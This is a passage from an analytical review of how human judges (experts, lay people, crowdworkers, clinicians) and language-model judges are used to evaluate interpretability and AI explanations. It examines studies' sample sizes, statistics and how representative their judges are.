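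The published margins of error give a rough estimate of how large a gap between experts and lay people the experiment could have missed. With 18 synthetic reference images, participants scored 72%, plus or minus 4 points (two standard errors), which implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of almost 10 points. Experts would have had to score about 12 points higher than lay people for an 80% chance of a significant result in this condition. The published test probably combined all the conditions, which would make it more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed a gap of a few points.

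To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide how large a difference would matter, and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends doing this before collecting data. They then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the chosen limits.

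The limits for equivalence depend on a judgement about how large a difference matters. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) considered a difference of 10 percentage points between models practically relevant in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. If the same limit applied to groups of people, the experts and lay people in the synthetic condition would have had to score within about 3 points of each other to count as equivalent, because the confidence interval extends about 7 points either way. With a limit of 5 points, 23 participants could not have shown equivalence in that condition even if both groups had scored the same. An 80% chance of showing it would require about 65 experts and 65 lay people, if the groups really are equal.

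The experiment is much more informative about the ranking of the two kinds of images. The lead of natural images did not differ significantly between experts and lay people either (interaction p = .53), but every participant saw both kinds of images, so differences in general ability cancel out. The published test statistics imply that the two groups' leads differed by about 8% of the average lead, with a 90% confidence interval that extends only to about 31%. If natural images led by 14 points on average, for instance, the groups' leads probably differed by less than 5 points. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that natural images were better for both groups, but weaker evidence that lay people did as well as experts.

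### Moving the test to Mechanical Turk

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and supported this choice by citing the finding of no significant difference between experts and lay people.

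More convincingly, they also repeated the original comparison of natural and synthetic images with 260 Mechanical Turk workers, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory. The table shows the results next to those of the two laboratory experiments, all with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images.

| Participants | Natural images | Synthetic images | Lead |
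|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, laboratory | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
| 10 experts and 13 lay people, laboratory | 91% | 72% | 19 points |
| 260 Mechanical Turk workers | 84% | 65% | 19 points |

Natural images helped more than synthetic ones each time. Their lead was smaller among the 10 experts, but the three experiments tested different sets of units, so this may not mean that experts get more out of synthetic images than lay people do. In the second experiment, where both groups saw the same images, there was little sign that experts did.

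In the new task with covered photographs, 50 workers in each of five conditions passed the quality checks. They chose correctly 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with synthetic images made by feature visualization. Accuracy was 66% or 67% with natural images, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the most important part, so feature visualization had no clear advantage over ordinary photographs.

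### The researchers as the expert baseline

For comparison, the two first authors did the task in all five conditions. They scored 1% to 6% higher than the workers, and the paper treats their scores as an upper limit on human performance.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the two authors had also designed the task, were certainly motivated, and saw the same images repeatedly as they worked through the conditions. These advantages should have widened their lead, so the fact that it was small suggests that knowledge of neural networks helps little in this task.

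But experts also had little to gain. A simple rule, choosing the copy whose main object is less covered, was right 63% of the time without any reference images. If the reference images contain little usable information about the unit, expertise can't help much in interpreting them. A fairer test would use units whose reference images do help, and check whether they help experts more than lay people.

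Researchers still judge their own work. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), they rated whether features were interpretable as "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". To reduce bias, they then had 16 students without specialist knowledge of interpretability rate features the same way. This checks whether others also find the features interpretable, but it measures only perceived understanding.

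### Nine models and a selected crowd

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues reused the original picture test to find out whether larger, more accurate vision models are easier to understand. They compared nine models using 767 units and over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers. With natural images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine and the one used in the earlier experiments.

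Even 80% accuracy overstates how well people understood the units, because they were choosing between the photographs that activated each unit most and least. When the researchers tested two of the models with less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply, even for photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, and with synthetic images it was close to chance. People who can recognize the photographs that activate a unit most may therefore be unable to predict how it responds to more ordinary ones.

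There were many participants, but they came from a narrow population. As in the 2021 study, workers had to live in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. They also needed at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The researchers then rejected 43% of the responses, partly because workers had failed practice questions, rushed or taken part before. These checks are a sensible way to reduce careless answers, but they also remove people who try and don't understand the task.

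The pilot study is weak evidence that the choice of judges could matter. Its participants were the first authors and other members of their laboratory, and their scores differed by about 10 points between GoogLeNet and a version of another network trained to resist manipulated images. In the main study, crowdworkers' scores for these two models did not differ significantly with synthetic images. The pilot was small, so the discrepancy may be due to chance. But laboratory members might also notice differences between models that crowdworkers miss, which would be an interaction between judges and models.

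### What has replaced the picture test

Later in 2023, Fel, Boissin and colleagues used a version of the task with covered photographs to test a new kind of synthetic image (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*). They analyzed answers from 174 people on Prolific. The new images helped people significantly more than the older ones, which were not significantly better than no images. In a pilot with 42 people, participants without reference images were right 83% of the time because one of the squares often covered only background, so the researchers changed the placement of the squares for the main experiment.

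The original picture test has a similar weakness. Some of Borowski's participants said they could often find the right photograph by ruling out the wrong one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People still scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, when guessing would give 50%.

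The new baselines reverse the ranking of the two models. In the 2023 study, the first scored 83% and the second 80%, but the second scored about 27 points above its new baseline and the first about 23. Better judges would not have prevented this error, because it came from the task. For the same reason, similar scores for experts and lay people may partly reflect a similar ability to rule out wrong answers.

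Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they think the feature is active, and in the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features come from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. The study tested six models with 377 people and found that four newer general-purpose models had less interpretable features than an older type of model of similar size. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the newer models, although it scored lowest on the clicking task.

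All 377 participants were native English speakers, which matters more here than in the picture test. Someone can click on a beak without knowing the word for it, but the second task requires a written description. Two other AI models then score the descriptions, one by comparing them with images and the other by comparing them with one another. A vague description could mean that the feature is unclear or that the participant lacks the right word.

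Smaller studies also combine naming and prediction. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people named two features, one for leafless branches and one for water, and then marked how strongly each would respond in different parts of new images. The two features took them 25 minutes on average. Picture matching is also still used. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), participants chose which of two groups of 24 images best matched a third group.

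Such experiments are slow and expensive, so Zimmermann and others have also automated the picture test. Their method replaces people's choices with a measure of how similar two images look, and Colin and colleagues say its scores correlate with human results. How well this proxy represents human judgement depends heavily on whose answers researchers used to validate it.

### Why expertise might not matter here

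In the picture test, people match images by appearance. Participants said they looked for colors, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, which people can see without training in machine learning. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the reference images were the "favorite images" of a computer program, so they didn't need to know what a unit or an activation is. In the 2023 study, workers only had to say which set of reference images a photograph fitted better.

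Participants could also learn during the test. Borowski explained the task to each person individually, and the computer showed the right answer after every choice. Lay participants in particular said that this feedback helped them find new strategies. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh had no comparable way to discover that the highlights were not meant to mark diseased body parts. Feedback might also reduce the difference between experts and lay people on other tasks, but people who use explanations in practice seldom get feedback.

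The result therefore doesn't apply to explanations that contain technical terms, charts or numbers, where training can matter a lot. It also may not cover everything experts do with such images. To repair a model, an engineer has to decide what a unit's behavior means for the rest of the network, which is a different skill from choosing between two photographs.

### What nobody varied

None of these studies compared people who differ in culture, language, or familiarity with the objects in ImageNet. The paper on the laboratory experiments gives participants' ages and genders but not their nationality or education. The 13 lay people did not know neural networks, but they may have resembled the experts in most other ways.

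Familiarity with the objects could matter for some units, though it should hardly matter for those that respond to stripes or colors. Fel and colleagues tested units for categories including Kerry Blue Terriers, Giant Schnauzers, cowboy boots and apiaries. Someone who has never seen an apiary could still match boxes that look alike, but might not know which part of the picture is important. In the 2021 study, recognizing the object was also rarely enough, because the reference images seldom had the same ImageNet label as the photograph in question.

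Cultural differences in attention could affect the ranking of natural and synthetic images. The photographs that most activate a unit for feathers will mostly show whole birds, often against leaves or sky, so a participant has to guess which of these the unit responds to. If East Asians attend more to the background, as some psychological research suggests, they might more often pick the leaves or the sky. Synthetic images are supposed to show only what activates the unit, so they might help East Asians more than Americans. Researchers could test this by showing both groups both kinds of images for the same units, including some units that respond to backgrounds. Attending to the background should help with those units.

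## The same explanation read by people with different professional training

Lay people and experts did not differ significantly on the picture test for vision units, but participants only had to match images. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI judged robots that explained their moves in words or in numbers.

### Reasons, announcements and bare numbers

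Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped on another planet. They watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in the text they displayed. One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language, one only announced the move ("I will move right"), and one displayed a few unlabeled numbers.

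The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each possible action is likely to bring in a given situation. The robots' algorithm had learned these estimates by trial and error, and a robot takes the action with the highest one. Readers can therefore see from the Q-values which action ranks highest and by how much, but not why.

The participants were 96 students on an AI course at an American university, who had already taken exams on this type of algorithm, and 83 American Mechanical Turk workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and level of education. Each participant ranked the robots from first to third on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they were, how confident the participant was that the robots could do the task, and whether they deserved another chance after failing.

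Everyone gives out one first, one second and one third place, so neither group can rank the robots higher overall. The population effect in the score model is therefore zero by design, and any difference between the groups is an interaction. Rankings also avoid differences in how people use a rating scale. But they measure opinions, so the study can't show which group understood the robots better.

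Overall, both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons, but they differed on the other two. The students' odds of ranking the numbers robot higher were 2.15 times the crowdworkers' odds. For example, if 20% of the crowdworkers had ranked it above last place, about 35% of the students would have done so. The crowdworkers had more confidence in the announcing robot than in the numbers robot, while the students had about equal confidence in both.

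The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, yet they ranked the numbers robot as more intelligent (p = 0.011). The crowdworkers showed no clear preference on intelligence but ranked the announcing robot above the numbers robot on the other four questions. Ehsan and colleagues found no significant difference when they directly compared the two groups' intelligence rankings of the numbers robot (p = 0.178).

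In their written comments, many students took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work and expected to use them for debugging, even if they couldn't yet make sense of them. Some crowdworkers were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. That seems right for the crowdworkers who admired numbers they couldn't understand, but a little harsh on the students. A few of them worked out that the robot always chose the action with the highest number, which is correct and useful for predicting its moves. Of the three explanations, only the numbers came directly from the robot's decision process. Both groups preferred the explanation in words, which came from a system trained to produce what a person might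 say while making the same moves. It was therefore designed to be plausible, with no guarantee that it was faithful.

The question about intelligence also had no right answer among the options. All three robots ran on the same algorithm, so they were equally intelligent, but participants could not give ties.

In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use the numbers robot as an example of an explanation that misleads people without anyone intending it. They warn that someone could exploit the same effect by displaying manipulated numbers to gain users' trust.

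### Expertise in AI, in the subject and in the tool

A reader of an explanation can be an expert in AI, in the subject the AI deals with, or in the tool that produces the explanation. A radiologist knows what a collapsed lung looks like and a machine learning engineer knows how a model learns to detect one, but neither necessarily knows what red means in a SHAP chart.

Ehsan and colleagues varied their participants' expertise in AI. None of the participants had relevant expertise in the subject, a rescue on an imaginary planet, and because labels were missing from the display, none started with expertise in reading it. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh, by contrast, knew about jaundice but not about AI or heat maps.

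People with expertise in AI may still not understand an interpretability tool. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using such tools and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) cites the study as evidence that data scientists rely too heavily on AI when they get explanations. The study had no lay comparison group, so its participants may still have done better than people without technical training. But researchers can't assume that technically trained judges have read a chart correctly.

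Researchers also cannot rely on experienced people's impression that a tool is easy to understand. In *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), the more experienced participants generally found two explanation systems easy to understand, while only one of the less experienced participants did. Yet only half of the experienced developers saw any benefit in the systems for finding faults, and the other half were neutral. The two groups differed in how well they thought they understood the systems, and Kaur's results suggest that such impressions can be wrong.

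Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Some clinicians had developed informal expertise by experimenting with AI systems at work. From explanations, clinicians wanted to learn how to act on an output, while AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance metrics. An explanation that AI experts consider complete could therefore leave out what a clinician needs most.

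### Text, bar charts and experience with AI

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest sign that AI experience might reverse a ranking. In the study, 283 people on Prolific predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

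Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion. Others also saw which facts about the student had counted for or against graduation, shown as colored highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or text. The table shows how often participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Ideally, they would switch often when the AI was right and rarely when it was wrong.

| Explanation and participants | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong |
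|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |

When the advice was wrong, the format that misled people most often depended on whether they had experience with AI. It was text for people without experience and bar charts for people with it.

This reversal comes from a small number of people. Spillner and colleagues don't state how many participants had AI experience, but their averages allow an estimate. Across all formats, wrong advice changed a right answer in 34% of cases. The rate was 32.3% among people with AI experience and 40.2% among people without it, so about 78% of the cases must have come from people with experience. The same calculation for right advice gives 77%. If people in both groups contributed cases at similar rates, about 60 of the 283 participants had no AI experience, and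 only about 16 of those saw the text.

Each participant received four wrong suggestions and probably first answered correctly in two or three of those cases. The 73.3% is therefore based on roughly 40 decisions by 16 people.

The statistical analysis supports only part of the pattern. Spillner and colleagues modeled all cases in which participants disagreed with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Text increased switching significantly less among people with AI experience than among others, but the effect of bar charts did not differ significantly between the two groups. The 59.0% for bar charts comes from a descriptive breakdown, which justifies another experiment but not a decision to stop showing charts to engineers.

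The formats also differed in content. ChatGPT wrote the texts from the model's importance scores and added possible reasons for the scores. One text attributes the negative effect of being male to "societal and behavioral factors", which are not in the scores. The texts may have persuaded people without AI experience because they gave reasons, and a list of the same scores in words might have persuaded them less.

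Participants often gave the explanations little attention. They spent less than five seconds on them in 44.8% of cases, and 87% of those tested missed an instruction hidden in an explanation. But that instruction appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and participants took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them.

Participants also reported their own "AI experience", which in 2025 could mean anything from training models to chatting with ChatGPT. The experienced group may therefore have little in common with Ehsan's students, who had to pass a knowledge test. Most of the group may have been people who had seen chatbots make mistakes, which would explain why they were more skeptical of fluent text. They were also slightly less likely than others to accept correct advice, so some of their resistance to wrong advice may have come from general caution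 rather than better understanding.

### Physicians and people standing in for patients

Medical studies usually compare people with different levels of medical expertise. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes a study in which physicians and "patient proxies", who stood in for patients, judged AI explanations in a clinical scenario. Both groups valued causal explanations, which cite what led to a result, and mechanistic ones, which describe the process behind it. The proxies were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations.

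*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* gives an example of a counterfactual explanation of a mammogram, "If these pixels were not white, I would not have diagnosed a tumor." A physician may find this unhelpful because it doesn't mention any medical sign. Someone without medical training may welcome it because it answers the obvious question of why the system gave this diagnosis and not another.

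The news report uses "patient proxies" and "patients" interchangeably, but being ill might change how people judge counterfactuals in particular. A proxy judging a scenario may find it interesting to learn what would have changed the diagnosis, but a patient who has just been told she has a tumor may find that information useless or upsetting unless it involves something she can still change.

With stand-ins, the groups differ in role as well as in medical training. Physicians who judge a diagnosis are doing something close to their normal work, while stand-ins have to imagine being patients. Either difference could explain the gap in satisfaction. Including actual patients would help separate the two effects and test whether stand-ins are good enough for future studies.

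*Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kazokas, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, found a different split in a scenario about a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumor. Doctors preferred brief causal explanations, and patients preferred long mechanistic ones. Doctors were also less satisfied overall, which is a population difference. The preferences are an interaction between population and explanation, but they might reflect length as much as type, since patients may have wanted more detail.

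Both results concern satisfaction or preference, so neither shows which explanations help people understand a diagnosis.

### Wrong advice about skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how explanations affected people's diagnoses. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them.

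All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, a text written by a language model, or nothing else. The table shows the change in lay people's accuracy in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
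| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations helped lay people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Text had the best overall result only because the AI was usually right, and the differences in overall accuracy between the displays were not significant. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, text would beat the bare prediction only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. So the ranking of explanations can depend on the AI's accuracy as well as on the people reading them.

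Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs without a list of options. The bare prediction helped most, raising the share of correct first diagnoses by 25.8 percentage points, and text helped least, raising it by 17.7. The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.268), and the physicians and lay people had different tasks and AI models, so the apparent reversal of the lay people's ranking is uncertain.

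The physicians' accuracy hardly fell when the AI was wrong. In Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's first author, Orson Xu, explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. He concludes that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

The physicians, however, had very little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI was wrong in an average of 2.5 of each physician's 12 cases. If those cases were as difficult as the rest, all 153 physicians together would have diagnosed only about 44 of them correctly without help, or 11 for each type of display. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have lost no accuracy. The lay people started at 69.7%, so wrong advice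 could lower their measured accuracy much more.

A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians. More of the students were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as being right only when the AI was right. This suggests that medical expertise offers some protection against deferring to the AI. But people who know little about skin disease can meet the definition without paying attention to the AI, because they would have been wrong anyway in the cases the AI got wrong. Counting how often participants adopted the AI's particular wrong diagnosis would measure deference better.

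Text explanations did have one advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with text (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This benefit remained when the AI was wrong, whereas text made the match worse for lay people in those cases. A hospital might therefore choose the prediction alone if it cares most about correct diagnoses, or add text if it wants doctors to know when to ask for a second opinion.

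Medical expertise may also protect people less when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. With text explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first, the largest increase among the four displays. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is only three or four people.

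## Who checks the labels given to features in language models

Feature labels can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows in advance what a feature responds to. There are also too many labels to check by hand. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual size of a sparse autoencoder at 16,384 to 262,144 features, while researchers who inspect features themselves typically manage about a hundred. So a language model usually judges the labels too, and people mostly confirm, on a few dozen features, that the model's judgments are reliable.

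### How a label gets its score

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, proposed a new way to train sparse autoencoders and wanted to show that it didn't make the features harder to understand. They tested 128 features from each autoencoder in three steps:

1. They ran text through the model and collected 15 passages in which the feature was active, with the activating words marked.
2. A language model read these passages and wrote a label of at most 30 words.
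3. A model judge, GPT-5-mini, saw only the label and 15 new passages, and listed the passages in which it expected the feature to be active.

The label's score is the share of new passages that the judge gets right. The last step is forward simulation with a language model in place of a person.

In one of their examples, the marked words are mostly "round" and "circular", in passages about bowls, craters and mosquito bites. The feature is labeled as responding to words for round or circular shapes. Five of the 15 new passages mention such shapes, including a watch bezel and a buried crater. A sixth mentions the "eleventh round" of a racing series, and the other nine have nothing to do with roundness.

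Suppose the feature is active in all six passages because it responds to the word "round" in any sense. A judge who takes the label literally picks only the five passages about shapes, gets 14 of the 15 passages right and gives the label a score of 93%. A judge who also picks the passage about the race gives the same label 100%.

A judge who picked nothing would still score 60%, since nine passages are inactive. Some researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on active passages with their accuracy on inactive ones. By that measure, the literal judge scores 92% and the judge who picks nothing scores 50%.

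### OpenAI's neurons and Anthropic's features

This procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. It then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token (a word or piece of a word) in other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real responses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Most explanations scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.160 in a sample of 400 of these neurons.

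Bills and colleagues also had human contractors write explanations, and these scored poorly too. When people compared explanations of the same neuron, they tended to prefer the higher-scoring one, especially if the gap in scores was large.

Neither comparison shows that people could use GPT-4's explanations. A language model scored the contractors' explanations too, so a description that made sense to people but not to the model would have counted as bad. The preferences are evidence only that the explanations seemed plausible.

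In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a small language model. One author rated how interpretable the features and the model's neurons were, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A different rater would probably also have found a large gap. Smaller gaps, such as those between two kinds of sparse autoencoder, might depend on which patterns a single rater recognized.

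### The judges in recent papers

More recent papers have used very different judges. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used crowdworkers in the United States. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two of its own authors, both interpretability researchers. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) used medical experts.

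| Paper | Judges | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers with over 10,000 approved tasks each | Pick the images that show what a label names | 13% of answers wrong in a test with clear concepts |
| Jin and colleagues | Three people recruited at a university | Label 30 features and predict where they are active | 97.3% of predictions matched GPT-5-mini's |
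| Liu and colleagues | Two of the authors | Rate the labels of 40 features | Same pass or fail as the model judge for 95.0% and 92.5% of features |
| Kim and colleagues | Three interpretability researchers | Decide whether labels fit and, if not, why | Kappa of 0.48 to 0.66 between researchers |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | Five medical experts | Use labels to predict where features are active | 27 of 30 predictions right |

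Only the crowdworkers and the medical experts had to take a label they had not written and apply it to new material. The others wrote their own labels or gave an opinion of existing ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues studied image models and asked crowdworkers to recognize things in photographs. An error rate of 13% makes the results unreliable for anything rare. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a ground beetle, a worker with that error rate will correctly pick about 9 of them and wrongly pick about 129 others. The researchers therefore showed workers more of the photographs likely to matter. They also combined two workers' answers with an estimate from SigLIP, an AI model that matches images to text.

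They compared five ways of writing labels, and the same one came first with and without SigLIP's estimates. For one of the two image models, adding the estimates changed which method came second, though the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. But the winning method uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so an evaluation that relies partly on SigLIP may not be neutral.

The error correction also assumes that workers make mistakes at random. A worker who doesn't know what a ground beetle looks like will probably mistake other beetles for it repeatedly, and so will other workers who don't know. Although the instructions suggested an image search for unfamiliar words, Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowdworkers might favor simple labels over more complex ones that require specialist knowledge. That would be an interaction between method and judge, since a method that writes specialized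 labels could lose with crowdworkers but win with entomologists.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of image models with attributes that people have already marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly, so it needs no new user studies. This takes little effort and can be repeated, but it makes the people who marked the photographs the judges of every feature. A feature for something they had no reason to mark can't get a good score.

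Bouchacourt and Brison, who work at the French health company Doctolib, studied features in a system that searches medical texts. Their experts read a label and a passage, then said on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active. The researchers averaged the five answers for each passage. The experts missed three passages where the feature was active and raised no false alarms.

This does test whether people can use the labels, but the test is small and its conditions are favorable. With 30 passages, 90% correct is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. Averaging also cancels out individual errors, so a single doctor would probably do worse. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the doctors checked only labels that already worked for the model judge. The test couldn't identify labels that work for doctors but not for the model, or show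 how well doctors can use ordinary labels.

### What a 97.3% match shows

Jin and colleagues concluded from their user study that GPT-5-mini was a suitable substitute for human judges. Each of their three annotators made 450 predictions (15 for each of 30 features) and differed from GPT-5-mini on only about 12 of those predictions.

Many of those predictions must have been easy. In the example about round shapes, the unrelated passages include one about stock traders and another about a Syrian widow. Almost any reader or language model would leave these out. Agreement on such passages is weak evidence of agreement on harder ones, such as one about the eleventh round of a race.

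The annotators made their predictions from labels they wrote themselves after reading the same 15 activating passages as the language model, not from the model's labels. The study therefore shows that people and the model reach similar predictions from the same evidence, but not that people understand the model's labels. The comparison wouldn't reveal a label that was too vague for a person but clear enough for GPT-5-mini.

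For comparing labels, it matters more whether people and the model agree on which features have high scores. The three annotators' scores had correlations of 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 with the model's. With only 30 features, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value between about 0.35 and 0.81.

The differences between such scores are often tiny. Four of the five kinds of sparse autoencoder in the paper scored between 91.2% and 92.4%. The annotators disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 2.7% of predictions, which is more than the 1.2-point gap between the highest and lowest of those four scores. People might rank the four differently if these disagreements were concentrated in one kind of autoencoder, but not if they were spread evenly. The annotators saw features from only two of the five kinds, so they could not have noticed most such changes in the ranking.

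Jin and colleagues claim only that their method leaves the features about as interpretable as before. The evidence is adequate for that claim, which doesn't require a precise ranking. It would be much weaker support for a claim that one method beat another by half a point.

It is also unclear whom the three annotators represent. The paper describes them as having "high-school-level English proficiency" and says the university paid them its standard rate for research participants. Their agreement with GPT-5-mini is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that people don't need excellent English for this task. But it shows at most that the model can stand in for people like them on passages like these. Three people may not represent even their own university. If a fifth of the people there read the passages quite differently, three chosen at random would include none of that fifth about half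 the time.

Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, and its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, so the results don't depend much on which of the two OpenAI models does the judging. But two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace judgments from a wider range of people.

Models from different companies may agree less. Liu and colleagues had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge explanations of how a feature's input relates to its effect, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge the same explanations. The two models agreed on whether an explanation passed in 80.4% of cases. DeepSeek agreed more often with the two human researchers, although the researchers rated only 40 of the 250 features.

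### When experts disagree about a label

The labels that Liu and colleagues study have three parts: what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. In their example, a feature responds to words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". The judges also had to classify the connection as "equivalent" if both sides express the same concept, a "shift" if they differ but have an understandable link, or a "break" if they have no such link.

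The two researchers agreed on whether an explanation was plausible for 37 of the 40 features, but they chose the same type of connection for only 28. One of the paper's main findings is that 70.7% of reliably explained features are shifts or breaks, and a language model made that classification. If two specialists from the same team often disagree about where a shift begins, the percentage could change noticeably with another judge. A person's background may also affect which links they find understandable. For example, someone who thinks of cats mainly as pest control might see less of a connection with "cute".

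Kim and colleagues asked three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability to diagnose the features of one sparse autoencoder. For each feature, the researchers saw passages that activated it, labels from three language models and automatic scores, and decided whether the labels fitted. If not, they had to say whether the labels had missed a surface pattern such as a shared prefix, had missed the context, or described a feature with no coherent pattern. They also looked for pairs of features that divided a concept arbitrarily. In one pair, the labels seemed fine until someone compared them. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state", which activated the other.

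Each researcher made final diagnoses for 85 to 106 features by hand, and a simple classifier extended their decisions to all 16,384. The share of well-explained features was 51%, 46% and 45% in the three sets of results. But one researcher's results had 70 features whose labels had missed a surface pattern, while another's had 1,187. Much of that gap may come from the classifier, which had only a handful of examples of this category.

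The kappas of 0.48 to 0.66 are also rough estimates, because any two of the researchers had only 16 to 25 hand-diagnosed features in common. Kim and colleagues found that the researchers disagreed mostly about how strict to be. Given a messy set of passages, one person saw a loose pattern and accepted the label, while another saw noise.

If a strict judge rejects more labels of every kind, the effect of strictness is like a population difference. Strictness interacts with the method if one method produces many borderline labels and another produces labels that are clearly right or clearly wrong. A lenient judge might then prefer the first method and a strict judge the second.

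The order in which people see the evidence can also affect their judgement. One of the three researchers read a summary of the models' labels before looking at the passages, and later reversed three decisions. The other two formed their own idea first and did not have this problem. A person who starts from the model's label may agree with it partly because they saw it first, which would make a model judge's decisions look closer to human judgement than they are.

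Human judges still helped to find incoherent features. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set that one of them had made with suggestions from a language model. A method based on automatic scores alone detected 10% of the features marked incoherent in the reference set, while the three researchers' results detected 67% to 87%. The reference set is one person's view, but the large difference suggests that labels can pass automatic scoring even when experts see no pattern in the features.

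### Whose answers language models resemble

If a model judge stands in for people, it matters which people it resembles. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared a GPT model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in dozens of countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less the model's answers resembled its people's (r = −0.70). On a task like the one with the monkey, the panda and the bananas, the model tended to group things by category, as people in WEIRD countries do.

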